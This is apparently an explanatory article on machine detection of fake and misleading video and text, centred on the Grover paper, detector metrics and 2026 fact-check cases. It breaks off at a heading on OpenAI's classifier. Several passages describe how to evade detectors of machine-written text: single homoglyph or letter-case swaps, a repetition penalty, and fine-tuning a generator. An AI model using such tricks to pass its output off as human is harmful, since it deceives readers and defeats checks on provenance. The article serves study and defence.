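# Detecting fake and misleading video by machine: from "Defending Against Neural Fake News" to the tests of 2026

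## What counts as a fake video, and how detectors are scored

Fake video detection is the use of software to judge whether a video is what it appears to be. Social media platforms use it to decide which uploads to label, journalists to check footage before they publish, and companies to catch impersonators on video calls. One influential idea in the field comes from research on written news. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" (2019) introduced Grover, a language model that writes fake news articles, and proposed that the best program for recognising such articles is the model that writes them. Whether anything similar holds for video depends largely on what counts as a fake and what counts as detecting it well.

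A generator is a model that produces text, images, audio or video. A detector is a program that scores how likely an item is to be machine-made, or how likely it is to be misleading. Much of the confusion about what detectors can do comes from using one word for both tasks.

### Machine-made and misleading are different things

On 26 August 2026 part of a Himalayan glacier collapsed and flash floods struck Nepal, killing hundreds of people. Soon afterwards, helicopter footage of an Alaskan glacier spread online with captions that wrongly identified it as the one that had caused the disaster. In *Old video of Alaskan glacier* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact traced the footage to a pilot who had filmed it in 2024 and reposted it, correctly captioned, five days before the floods. Nothing in the footage is artificial, so a detector that looks for traces of a generator should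 not flag it.

The reverse happened in November. A TikTok account posted a clip of enormous waves pouring over a beachfront, with the platform's label "Contains AI-generated media". Three days later a Threads account posted the same clip as news from Gordon's Bay, South Africa, and warned of damage to coastal properties. Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, found no established news outlet that had reported such waves, and noted that the clip shows vehicles on top of what appear to be houses (*FAKE Video Shows 'Powerful Waves' Hitting Gordon's Bay, South Africa*, 2026).

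So "did a machine make this?" and "does this mislead?" need separate answers, and together they give four cases.

| | Does not mislead | Misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **A camera recorded it** | The glacier footage, captioned by its pilot as Alaska | The same footage, captioned as the cause of the Nepal flood |
| **A machine made it** | The wave clip on TikTok, labelled as AI-generated | A fabricated clip of a flood wave hitting a village street in Nepal |

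The village clip is the kind of fake video most people picture. In *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, Atkinson (2026) reports that buildings in the clip turn into boulders and a man briefly separates into two people. Google's software also found a watermark in the clip, a hidden signal that some generators place in their output.

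A clip usually moves from the left column to the right because of its caption. The glacier footage has the same pixels in both cells. A program that reads only the pixels therefore cannot determine whether a video misleads, however good the program becomes, because two copies of one file can have different correct answers. A program that also reads the caption, or checks it against the news, at least has the relevant information. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of detection and related methods: a detector's result can justify a closer look, but it cannot by itself establish factual truth.

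Fact-checkers can sometimes show that a video is misleading without establishing its origin. After the Nepal flood, people shared a clip of an elephant rescuing a man from the water. In *Clip of elephant rescuing man does not show this week’s flood* (2026), Full Fact could not verify where the clip came from but found copies online from at least 9 August, more than two weeks before the flood. Atkinson placed the scene in India, where a news outlet had posted it as flooding in Assam. In *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*, Borkotoky (2026) reports that the clip shows physically impossible things and that a detection tool identified it as AI-generated. These accounts of its origin conflict, but the Nepal caption is false under either.

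Less misleading material is machine-made than one might guess. Borkotoky surveyed fact checks of that season's floods and found that most of the fabrications were not made by machines. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. That figure isn't limited to video, and it reflects what the charity chooses to check, so it is a poor estimate of what circulates. Still, even a perfect detector of machine-made content would flag nothing in most of the cases Full Fact checks.

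### Kinds of fake video

Three kinds of video come up again and again in the research, and each leaves a detector with different evidence.

A face-swap deepfake is real footage in which a model has replaced a person's face or facial movement. The background, body and camera motion are genuine, so the traces of manipulation are in and around the face. The word "deepfake" probably dates from 2017, when a Reddit user of that name shared face-swapped videos, according to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026). The paper is mainly about impersonation during live calls, and it argues that recognising a deepfake and preventing the fraud are separate tasks. A warning may come after the victim has sent the money, or the victim may ignore it. Someone who received a call from an impostor posing as a Ferrari executive stopped the attempt without a detector, by checking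 whether the caller knew something the real executive would also know.

In a fully generated video, a model makes every frame from a text prompt or a starting image. There is no original footage underneath and there may be no face, so a detector that relies on blinking or the edge of a jawline has little to analyze.

Real video can mislead without a generator if it is edited or miscaptioned. *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster* (Nicholas, 2026), another AAP check, found that one supposed Nepal clip, with more than 360,000 views, was footage of a 2021 landslide in Atami, Japan, reversed but otherwise unchanged. Staged scenes can also mislead without a generator. Borkotoky describes a video of supposed flood victims' bodies in Assam that an Instagram creator had uploaded, with a laughing emoji, more than two weeks before the flood began.

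These categories can overlap in a single clip, which may have a genuine opening, a generated middle and a replaced soundtrack. Jia and colleagues therefore count a video as synthetic only if a generative step materially changed the property that someone is asking about. Under that rule, a clip with a cloned voice over genuine pictures is synthetic as evidence of what a politician said, but genuine as evidence of where the politician stood.

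### From labelled examples to a verdict

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. To build one, researchers collect many videos that they know are fake and many that they know are genuine, and label each one. They feed the videos in batches to a neural network, which turns each video into a number between 0 and 1. At first the numbers are useless, but after each batch a training procedure compares them with the labels and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings, so that fakes come out nearer 1 and genuine videos nearer 0. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the settings and test the network on videos it has not processed before.

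The output is still only a score. To get a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, and flag everything above it.

A detector's scores can vary widely within one video, particularly a long one. In October 2026 people shared, as though it were real, an AI-generated video about a man who raises an injured polar bear cub. Lead Stories cut three nine-second samples from the two-and-a-half-minute video and ran them through a commercial detector, Sightengine (*FAKE Video Of Man Who Rescues, Raises, Releases Injured Polar Bear Cub*, 2026). Every sample had moments rated 99% likely to be AI-generated, but the middle one also had a moment rated 1%. Any verdict on the whole video therefore depends on how the tool, or the person using it, combines these scores.

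### Four measures on ten clips

Suppose a detector scores ten clips, of which four are fake and six genuine. In order of score they are:

| Clip | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | fake | fake | genuine | fake | genuine | fake | genuine | genuine | genuine | genuine |
| Score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

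With the threshold at 0.5 the detector flags A, B, C and D.

Fake recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of fakes that the detector flags. Here it catches three of four, or 75%.

The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that a detector wrongly flags. Here the detector wrongly flags one of the six genuine clips, clip C, so the rate is about 17%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes and the share of genuine items that the detector classifies correctly. Here those shares are 75% and 83%, so balanced accuracy is 79%. Guessing gives 50%. Ordinary accuracy is similar here, at eight out of ten, but it is misleading when one class dominates the test. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake image detectors, 79% of the items are fake by design. A program that called everything fake would have 79% accuracy there but only 50% balanced accuracy.

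AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. The ten clips give 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B outscore all six genuine clips, D outscores five (all but C) and F outscores four. The fake therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, an AUC of 87.5%. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and one below 50% tends to score genuine items above fakes.

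Changing the threshold trades missed fakes against false alarms. Lowering it to 0.33 catches all four fakes but wrongly flags two genuine clips, which doubles the false positive rate to 33%. Raising it to 0.78 flags no genuine clips but misses half the fakes. The AUC stays at 87.5% because the order of the clips doesn't change. A detector with a high AUC may therefore have a good threshold, but the AUC doesn't show whether anyone has found it. For this reason many researchers also report recall at a fixed false positive rate, typically 5%. With these ten clips, a 5% limit allows no false alarms, since even one would make the rate 17%, so the best possible recall is 50%.

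### What a flag is worth

None of these measures gives the chance that a flagged video is fake, which is what a platform's moderator or an accused uploader most wants to know. That chance depends on the base rate, the share of checked videos that are fake.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 1% are generated, and its detector has 90% fake recall and a 5% false positive rate. The detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 generated videos, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones. Only about 15% of its 58,500 flags are correct.

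Now let 20% of uploads be generated and leave the detector alone.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Generated videos | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Generated videos flagged (90%) | 9,000 | 180,000 |
| Genuine videos | 990,000 | 800,000 |
| Genuine videos flagged (5%) | 49,500 | 40,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 82% |

The share of flags that are right is the detector's precision. With π for the base rate, the general formula is

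precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

When few videos are fake, the second term in the denominator, which represents false positives, can outweigh the first, so cutting false positives raises precision far more than catching the last few fakes. Jia and colleagues calculate that with a 1% base rate, 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, only 48% of flags are right. The effect can also reverse a ranking of detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single image detector with an ensemble of several. The ensemble's false positive rate is more than nine times higher, and at a 1% base rate its precision is 13%, against 57% for the single detector.

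Some current detectors have false positive rates above 5%. The detector in *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026), tuned to catch 90% of generated videos, wrongly flagged 26% of authentic clips from a standard collection. At those rates, on the imaginary platform with 1% generated uploads, about 3% of flags would be correct. The paper warns against accusing anyone based on the detector's scores alone.

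Nobody knows the base rate, and it differs between streams of video. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), the digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If half of the imaginary platform's uploads were generated, 95% of its flags would be right. But Farid's estimate can't be used as the platform's base rate, because "fake" and "generated" are different categories and widely viewed content is a small, unrepresentative share of uploads. A fact-checker who receives only suspicious clips works at a much higher base rate than a platform scanning everything, and can reasonably trust the same tool's flags more.

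### Why test scores fall in use

A detector's recall and false positive rate usually change outside the laboratory, though the arithmetic so far assumes they stay the same. In training, a detector can learn any pattern that separates the real examples from the fake ones, whether or not that pattern is a trace of generation.

Sometimes the regularity is specific to particular generators. An unseen generator is one whose output the detector was not trained on. Companies release new models constantly, so most detectors in use face some. Researchers simulate this by leaving some generators out of training. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) uses ten generators for training, including Gen-3 and Pika-1.0, and adds newer ones such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 for testing. Results on such tests can be erratic. On one large benchmark that Jia and colleagues review, the detector I3D reached an AUC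 of 89.1% on videos generated from a starting image but 61.2% on videos from closed-source generators, while TimeSformer scored 75.5% on the first group and 86.5% on the second. A low score therefore does not rule out that an unfamiliar model made the video.

In other cases the regularity is a shortcut, a feature such as clip length or a logo that has nothing to do with generation but happens to separate fake from genuine video in the training data. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) lists resolution, frame rate and bitrate among the shortcuts in existing collections, and *RobustSora* (2025) also identifies the watermarks that generators put on their own videos as a shortcut.

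*Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the genuine and generated clips in GenVidBench, a widely used test set, can be told apart almost perfectly without looking at the images. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others as changes from their neighbours, and a program can read which are which from the file without decoding the picture. The median genuine clip in GenVidBench is 250 frames long and the median generated clip 16. Counting the frames of each type separated the two classes with an AUC of 99.9%.

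Published detectors can benefit from the same accident. ReStraV, for example, samples repeated frames when a clip has a low frame rate, as most of the generated clips in GenVidBench do. When the team re-encoded every clip at eight frames per second, the genuine ones produced repeats too, and ReStraV's AUC fell from 85% to 60%. The same features reach 59% when used to tell one collection of genuine videos from another.

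Detectors can wrongly flag many more genuine clips when the clips come from an unfamiliar collection. Cakiroglu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the genuine clips in its own training benchmark, then tested it on genuine clips from other collections. Four detectors each flagged 15% or more of the clips in at least one of these. On the platform with 1% generated uploads, a rise in this rate from 5% to 15% cuts the share of flags that are correct from 15% to about 6%, even if the detector still catches as many fakes. Resetting the threshold on genuine videos from the new collection brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer fakes.

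## Grover, 2019: a news generator used as its own detector

In 2019 people wrote nearly all fake news themselves. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI expected machines to take over part of this work, so they built a model that could write fake news in order to learn how to detect it. The model, Grover, specialises in news. Like other language models, it writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Surprisingly, when the team retrained Grover as a detector, it identified Grover's articles better than any other detector they tried. On the project page, *Grover* (2019), they attribute this to the generator's familiarity with its own "habits, quirks, and traits", a figurative description of a fairly exact mechanism.

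### The adversary and the verifier

The team took its method from computer security, where researchers define an attacker's goals and abilities before designing a defence. In the team's framework, an adversary produces fake stories to order, either to go viral and earn advertising money or to push a particular message. A verifier classifies stories as real or fake. The adversary's stories must seem realistic to both human readers and the verifier.

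The verifier has unlimited real news but very few fakes from any given adversary. This matches how platforms work. When a platform blocks an account, the account's stories become training examples, but the adversary can open a new account, which will have published almost nothing. So the number of examples a detector needs matters as well as its final accuracy.

In the framework, the verifier separates real stories from fake ones, but in the experiments the two labels are "human" and "machine". To make the machine-written articles, the team gave Grover the details of genuine articles from April 2019 and had it write new bodies for them. Since a machine can also write a true story, the accuracy figures show only how well a detector recognises machine writing, not how well it recognises false stories.

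### How Grover writes an article

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole document x is the product of these:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

To write, the program draws a token from the first distribution, adds it to the text, computes the next distribution and draws again.

An ordinary model treats a document as one undivided run of text, which gives an adversary little control over the output. Grover divides an article into five fields: the web domain that publishes it, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. Generating these in one fixed order would have made some requests impractical, such as writing a headline for a finished body, and training the model on every order would have meant covering 5! = 120 orders. Grover instead puts whichever fields the user has supplied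 into a standard order, adds a marker that opens the missing field, and samples tokens until it produces the marker that closes it. In training, the team split each article's fields into two sets, and the model learned to predict the first set and then the second.

The paper's running example is an article in the style of the *New York Times*, headlined "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". The user supplies the domain, date and headline, and Grover writes the body. It can then invent an author and replace the headline with one that fits the body better.

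Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full. The team trained Grover in three sizes: Grover-Base with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), Grover-Large with 355 million and Grover-Mega with 1.5 billion. They trained it on RealNews, a collection of news articles they extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. RealNews stops at March 2019, so the April articles in the tests were new to the model.

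The team then asked paid workers to rate articles from 1 to 3 for style, content and overall trustworthiness. For trustworthiness, 2 meant that something seemed "a bit fishy" and 3 meant that the article could come from a source the rater would trust. Propaganda from sites such as Infowars and Natural News averaged 2.19, and propaganda rewritten by Grover averaged 2.42, a modest gain. Some of that gain may come from a change of house style. In the example the paper prints, Grover turned a Natural News article against water fluoridation into one that imitates HuffPost.

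### Turning the generator into a detector

To predict the next token, a network condenses all the text before it into a list of numbers. The team added a small layer that turns the list computed at the end of an article into two scores, one for "human" and one for "machine". They then trained the network on labelled articles, much as one trains any classifier, except that this network had already learned to write news.

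The team trained the detectors on 10,000 articles, half written by people and half by machine, and used another 2,000 to choose settings and 8,000 for the test. Grover's rivals, trained on the same articles, were BERT, GPT-2 and FastText, a far simpler program. BERT, a language model from Google, uses the words on both sides of a gap and normally makes a better classifier than a left-to-right model. The team gave it extra training on RealNews so that unfamiliarity with news would not hold it back. For each pairing of generator and detector, the team tried several generator settings and reported the result for the one that was hardest for that detector.

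| Detector (parameters) | Accuracy on Grover-Base | On Grover-Large | On Grover-Mega | On Grover-Mega, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega (1.5 billion) | 99.8% | 98.5% | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Grover-Large (355 million) | 98.4% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| BERT-Large (355 million) | 97.5% | 75.9% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 70.1% | 78.8% |
| Grover-Base (124 million) | 89.2% | 80.0% | 70.1% | 77.5% |
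| FastText (11 million) | 69.7% | 65.6% | 63.8% | 65.9% |

There are two versions of these results. In the version not shown in the table above, Grover-Mega detects its own text with 91.6% accuracy, while Grover-Large detects Grover-Mega's text with 79.5% accuracy and BERT-Large with 68.0%. The abstract's figure for the best rival, 73%, matches the table above but not this other version.

The paper's headline comparison, 92% for Grover-Mega against 73% for BERT-Large, mixes the effect of the type of model with the effect of size, since Grover-Mega is about four times as large. At equal size, Grover scored 80.8% against BERT's 73.1%, and the remaining 11 points come from moving up to the larger Grover. (With the other version's numbers, the two effects are about equal.) Being a generator doesn't seem to be enough to beat BERT, since GPT-2 also writes text left to right and scored below it.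 But GPT-2 had no special training on news, so this comparison can't separate the effect of generating text as Grover does from the effect of training on news.

In the last column, the detector receives two articles with the same headline, date and other details, one genuine and one from Grover, and has to give the machine-written one the higher machine score. AUC measures nearly the same thing, but without matching the articles in each pair. Every detector does better at this than at judging articles one at a time. A good part of the single-article error therefore comes from the threshold rather than the ranking.

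A detector trained on Grover's writing also worked on at least one other generator. Without retraining, Grover distinguished news written by the largest GPT-2 from genuine news with 96% accuracy, though GPT-2 is a similar model with the same architecture.

All these detectors had 5,000 examples of the adversary's writing. A second experiment gave the verifier only a few articles from an adversary using Grover-Mega with an unknown setting. The verifier could add any number of articles generated by a smaller Grover to its training set. With only the few Grover-Mega articles, accuracy stayed around 50%. With 16 to 256 of them plus thousands from Grover-Large, it rose to around 78%, and it climbed towards 92% as the share of Grover-Mega articles grew.

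This is probably the more useful result for a platform, which could start work on detecting a campaign with a few dozen articles and its own generator. But the substitute generator in the experiment was a smaller version of the adversary's model, trained on the same news, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the method works when the adversary's generator is unrelated to any the verifier has.

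### Why the generator has the advantage

In training, a language model predicts the next token of something a person wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own output. An odd word choice early on leaves it continuing a text unlike any it was trained on, which makes further odd choices more likely, an effect called exposure bias. The team measured it with perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under a model. Under Grover-Mega, articles sampled straight from Grover's own distribution had higher perplexity than articles by people, and the gap widened as the articles went on.

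The usual remedy is to stop the model from choosing very improbable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which Ari Holtzman of the Grover team co-wrote, introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. At each step the program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, scales those probabilities up so that they sum to one, and draws from the set. Suppose the candidates have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and p is 0.96. The first two add up to only 0.90, so the program also keeps the third, which brings the total to 0.97, and discards the fourth. The number of tokens kept varies from one where the next word is obvious to about a thousand where it isn't.

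Cutting the tail makes the text read better, but its absence is also a clue, because people do use improbable words. If Grover's probabilities describe human writing well, then each token a person writes falls inside the top 96% with probability 0.96, and the chance that all n tokens of an article do so is 0.96ⁿ. For n = 100 that is 1.7%, and for n = 500 it is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. A person's 500-token article should contain about 20 tokens from the tail. An article that Grover samples with p = 0.96 contains none, because the program draws only from the top 96%.

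To count tail tokens, though, a detector must compute where the tail begins, which depends on the generator's probabilities. A different model ranks the candidates differently, so some of the tokens that Grover was allowed to choose fall in the other model's tail. If, say, 3% of them did, the other model would count about 15 tail tokens in Grover's article and 20 in the human one. Counts in human articles vary by four or five either way, so the two would often be impossible to tell apart. The team explains Grover's advantage over BERT along these lines: Grover, or a closely related model, starts the tail where the generator did. Nobody programs the detector to count tail tokens, so this remains a hypothesis about what it learns in training.

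If this is right, detection should be hardest at an intermediate p. With p = 1 nothing is cut off, and exposure bias makes the text detectable. With a low p the cut is severe and easy to spot. The team found that detection was hardest at roughly p = 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the detector. The hardest p was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for a Grover of the same size, as expected if BERT gains little from a deeper cut.

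Later work on other generators fits this account. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, trained BERT on 250,000 GPT-2 samples and an equal number of human web texts. On 192-token excerpts, BERT was right 79% of the time when GPT-2 sampled from its full distribution and 81% at p = 0.96, so the missing tail hardly helped it. But *DetectGPT* (2023) found that sampling at p = 0.96 generally made detection easier for methods that work directly with a language model's token probabilities, which are the methods that should benefit from a missing tail.

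Ippolito and colleagues also tested top-k sampling, a cruder cut that always keeps the same number of tokens, in their case the 40 most probable. BERT caught that text 88% of the time. Students caught it 64% of the time after the researchers walked them through ten examples, compared with 71% for text with no cut. People notice a bizarre word but not the absence of unusual ones, so a change that makes machine text more convincing to readers can also make it easier for a detector to catch.

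The arithmetic also explains why detectors do much better on longer text. In the same tests, BERT's accuracy on text sampled with p = 0.96 or with no cut rose from 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% on the longest. *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover*, a small student project by Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), found the same pattern in Grover. The students fed it one machine-written article a sentence at a time, and it labelled the text human until there were five sentences. A fake news post on social media would often be shorter than that.

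The top-p artefact has not gone away with newer models. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated text with Meta's open model Llama-3.2-3B under 37 settings. They scored it with Binoculars, a detector that needs no training examples and uses the probabilities that two related language models assign to a text. Its AUC was 97% at p = 0.9 and above 99% at lower values of p.

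But when the same researchers switched to another setting, a mild repetition penalty that makes tokens less likely once the text has used them, the AUC of Binoculars fell to 7%, meaning it nearly always rated the human text as more machine-like. The penalty pushes the generator towards improbable words, which Binoculars treats as a sign of a human author. Anyone running the generator can easily change this setting, and a detector that relies on one clue has no defence against the change unless its builders planned for it. Dubois and colleagues also trained a classifier on a mixture of all the settings, and it was at least 95% accurate on each. But its accuracy dropped to 72% when they replaced the BBC articles used as human text in the test with news from another collection.

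### The case for releasing generators

The team concluded from its detection results that researchers should publish strong generators, because if the best detector is built from the generator, keeping the generator private deprives defenders of that detector. Rowan Zellers, who led the work as a PhD student, set out the argument in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. Zellers argued that Grover could do limited harm because it wrote below human quality at article length, and because an adversary would need a lot of human labour to keep its propaganda on message. Anyone serious could build something similar anyway. The data had cost the team $10,000 and the training $25,000, and a state or a well-funded group could afford a much larger model.

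The team published the two smaller models and gave Grover-Mega to more than 30 research groups that applied. Zellers conceded that the vetting was slow and that the team had made up the rules on its own. He called for shared norms, perhaps with reviewers voting on whether to publish a model. In September 2019 the team dropped the application form and let anyone download Grover-Mega.

The Grover paper's most important premise is that the best detector comes from the generator, and OpenAI had evidence against it within months. It trained detectors from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that doesn't generate text and shares neither architecture nor vocabulary with GPT-2. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the RoBERTa detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and consistently outperformed a detector made from a GPT-2 of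 equal size. The report describes this as "in part contrary" to the Grover result.

The two findings may be compatible. OpenAI owned the generator and could produce unlimited training text, while the Grover detectors had 5,000 examples each. A detector built from a model related to the generator may have an advantage when examples are scarce that shrinks as they become plentiful. This is a guess, because neither team varied both the choice of model and the number of examples. Both results do support a weaker premise, that defenders need a good supply of the generator's output and that having the generator is one way to get it.

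The second premise is that releasing a generator helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that release has benefits, but objected that it also enables misuse and that the defences "are not impenetrable". Adversaries can train a public model further on their own material, after which it no longer writes quite like the original. When OpenAI did this to GPT-2 with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detector fell to 76%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which studies terrorism and extremism, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that Grover detected only a small percentage of the output.

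Grover still labelled nearly all the human writing correctly, so "Defending Against Neural Fake News" concludes that there would be grounds for suspicion if even one or two per cent of the posts from a single network of accounts were flagged as machine-written. A detector that is nearly useless on a single post can still be useful on ten thousand from the same source if its false positive rate is very low.

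The argument also assumes that someone is willing to release the strongest generator. Today the companies that own the strongest language models sell access to the output and keep the weights (the trained parameters) private. Zellers had considered and rejected a roughly similar arrangement, in which researchers could query a model but not inspect it, arguing that it would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder research on defences.

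Outsiders can still buy a closed model's output and train a detector on it, as OpenAI did with RoBERTa. They can't do the tail count, because it requires the probabilities that the closed model gave each token. A substitute model may do worse. Fast-DetectGPT's designers recommend running that detector, the other training-free one that Dubois and colleagues tested, on the same model that generated the text. A smaller public model isn't a safe substitute, because OpenAI found that detectors trained on the output of small GPT-2 models did worse on that of larger ones.

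The Grover result still applies, though not in the way its developers intended. If a generator makes a good detector of its own writing, the company that owns it is in the best position to build that detector, and everyone else depends on the company's willingness to share it. The same problem arises with closed video generators.

### What Grover could not judge

The team acknowledged that its detectors work from the statistics of the wording and do not weigh evidence, whereas a person judges an article against what they know of the world. A test by GeekWire, a technology news site, illustrates this limit. Given the headline "Microsoft reportedly in talks to purchase Nintendo", Grover produced an article with share prices, anonymous sources and a line about requests for comment. The article also described Microsoft as avoiding hardware, with the Xbox console as the "classic example". A reader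 who knows what an Xbox is will notice the contradiction, but the detector has no such knowledge and would treat a sensible sentence with the same word statistics in the same way. The team suggested that later detectors should check claims against sources.

Another worry was that platforms would flag genuine news. The team proposed that platforms scan articles as YouTube scans uploads for pornography, but with people reviewing the results. Over 12,000 articles that the team distributed with Grover, the largest detector flags 3,751 of the 4,000 machine-written ones, a fake recall of 94%, and wrongly flags 649 of the 8,000 human ones, a false positive rate of 8%. At those rates, if 1% of articles were machine-written, only about one flag in ten would be right, which supports the call for human review. Some legitimate publishers add to the problem because they use programs to fill in article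 templates. The team found such sites in its own training data, and Grover could imitate them convincingly.

An adversary can also edit the output. For 97 of 100 machine-written articles that the largest detector had flagged with near-total confidence, replacing one well-chosen letter with a Greek or Cyrillic look-alike could flip the verdict to "human". Changing the case of one letter was enough for 96. The weakness comes from how Grover splits text into tokens. "Hospital" is one token, but "hospItal" becomes three, which can change the detector's score sharply. Most such changes fail (about 4% of the look-alike swaps worked), so the adversary has to be able to run the detector repeatedly, which is easy if it has been publicly released.

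"Defending Against Neural Fake News" considers only articles written entirely by a machine. It leaves other threats for later study, including genuine articles with a few altered sentences, machine-written comments, conversational programs, and fabricated images and video. Ji and colleagues began to study altered articles with a test of eight. They replaced sentences in genuine articles with sentences from other genuine articles. After enough replacements, Grover labeled all the altered articles machine-written, although people had written every sentence. It was apparently responding to the broken flow between sentences.

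## Text detectors after Grover: true machine text, a withdrawn classifier and a mathematical limit

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" labelled articles "human" or "machine" and drew conclusions about real and fake news. In August 2019, in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues tested the largest Grover detector on machine-written text that was sometimes true and sometimes false, retraining it for each task.

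Researchers have long used stylometry, the measurement of writing style, to work out who wrote a disputed document. Some have also used it to detect lies, because people's wording tends to change when they deceive. Schuster and colleagues suspected that a language model would write in much the same style whether or not its user meant to deceive.

### One model, true and false sentences

For their first dataset the researchers took CNN articles that came with questions and answers, added a question to the end of each article, and had Grover write the answer. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense, labelled the rest true or false by hand, and deleted the sentence containing the correct answer from the article. One article was about a tax on Argentine grain exports. When asked who had appealed for dialogue and respect, Grover named an opponent of the president, but the president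 had made the appeal. Grover was also asked what farmers thought of the tax, and the researchers accepted its answer as true. The setup imitates two people using the same auto-completion program, one keeping only its true suggestions and the other only its false ones.

The detector separated true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of this gain came from length. A single false statement made an answer false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a simple program that used only length reached 56%. On false answers of ten words or fewer, the detector's accuracy was 62%.

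The second dataset contained almost no machine-written text. The researchers took *New York Times* articles, deleted some occurrences of "not" and "no", and inserted the same number elsewhere, using GPT-2's probabilities to find places where a negation would read naturally. One altered article reversed a suggestion by Betsy DeVos, then the nominee for US education secretary, that some school officials should be allowed to carry guns against grizzly bears. With two such changes per article, the detector did barely better than guessing.

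| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web text by people and text by the largest GPT-2 | 94% |
| *New York Times* text, with and without one machine-written sentence at the end | 95% |
| CNN's answers and Grover's answers | 83% |
| Grover's true answers and Grover's false answers | 71% |
| *New York Times* articles, original and with ten negations changed | 65% |
| *New York Times* articles, original and with two negations changed | 53% |

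The second row shows that the detector could spot a single generated sentence in a long article if it had trained on similar examples (without them, its accuracy on that task was 37%), so the small size of the altered portion doesn't explain its poor results on negation. Those results do make the detector look a little worse than they should. When the researchers examined altered articles that readers had taken for originals, the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them.

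They also compared the detector with people, using F1, which combines fake recall with precision and is high only when both are high. On Grover's answers, the detector scored 0.71, a volunteer doing the same task scored 0.68, and another volunteer who could look things up scored 0.84. Each condition had only one volunteer, so the exact figures mean little, but a gap that size between the highest score and the other two is what one would expect if the lower scores came from a lack of knowledge about the world.

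### What remains of Grover's argument

To use Grover against fake news, a platform needs a detector that recognises machine writing. Schuster and colleagues accept this, and their experiments support it.

The platform also needs most machine-written news to be fake. That was a reasonable working assumption when few publishers used language models, but Schuster's group expected it to fail as writers adopted them, and it has. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) has its main finding as its title. The evidence comes from a commercial detector, Pangram, so the researchers ran a second one, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. The two agreed on 88.2%, and in 108 of the 118 disagreements Pangram classified the article as AI-written and GPTZero classified it as human-written. Even by GPTZero's lower count, machine text is now common in ordinary papers.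 If a local paper uses a model to write up a council meeting and a propagandist uses the same model to invent one, a detector of machine writing will probably flag both.

The detector also helps the platform only if liars leave the writing to a machine, and the negation test shows how little of it they need to leave. Schuster and colleagues cite psychological research that people who lie stay as close to the truth as they can, and an article with two words changed is still very close to the truth.

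Their evidence doesn't prove that no program could judge truth from the text alone. It comes from one 2019 detector, whose 71% accuracy was still better than the 50% expected by chance. Grover was trained on a lot of news but not to reason about claims. A much larger model might detect that a sentence is implausible, as a well-informed reader would.

In Grover's defense, platforms may want to know that a machine mass-produced some text whether or not the text is true. OpenAI's announcement of its own detector, discussed below, lists three uses: against automated misinformation campaigns, students who pass off a model's work as their own, and chatbots posing as people. All three involve deception about who wrote the text. Someone who uses one script to post as a hundred invented local residents is deceiving people even if every post is accurate, and a detector of machine writing addresses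 that deception directly. Schuster and colleagues accept this point, since they find stylometry effective against impersonation.

The reply works as long as the real residents mostly write their own posts. Once they use a model to tidy their grammar, the detector flags their posts too, and the platform has to rely on other evidence, such as which accounts post an item and how it spreads.

### OpenAI's classifier, January to July 2023

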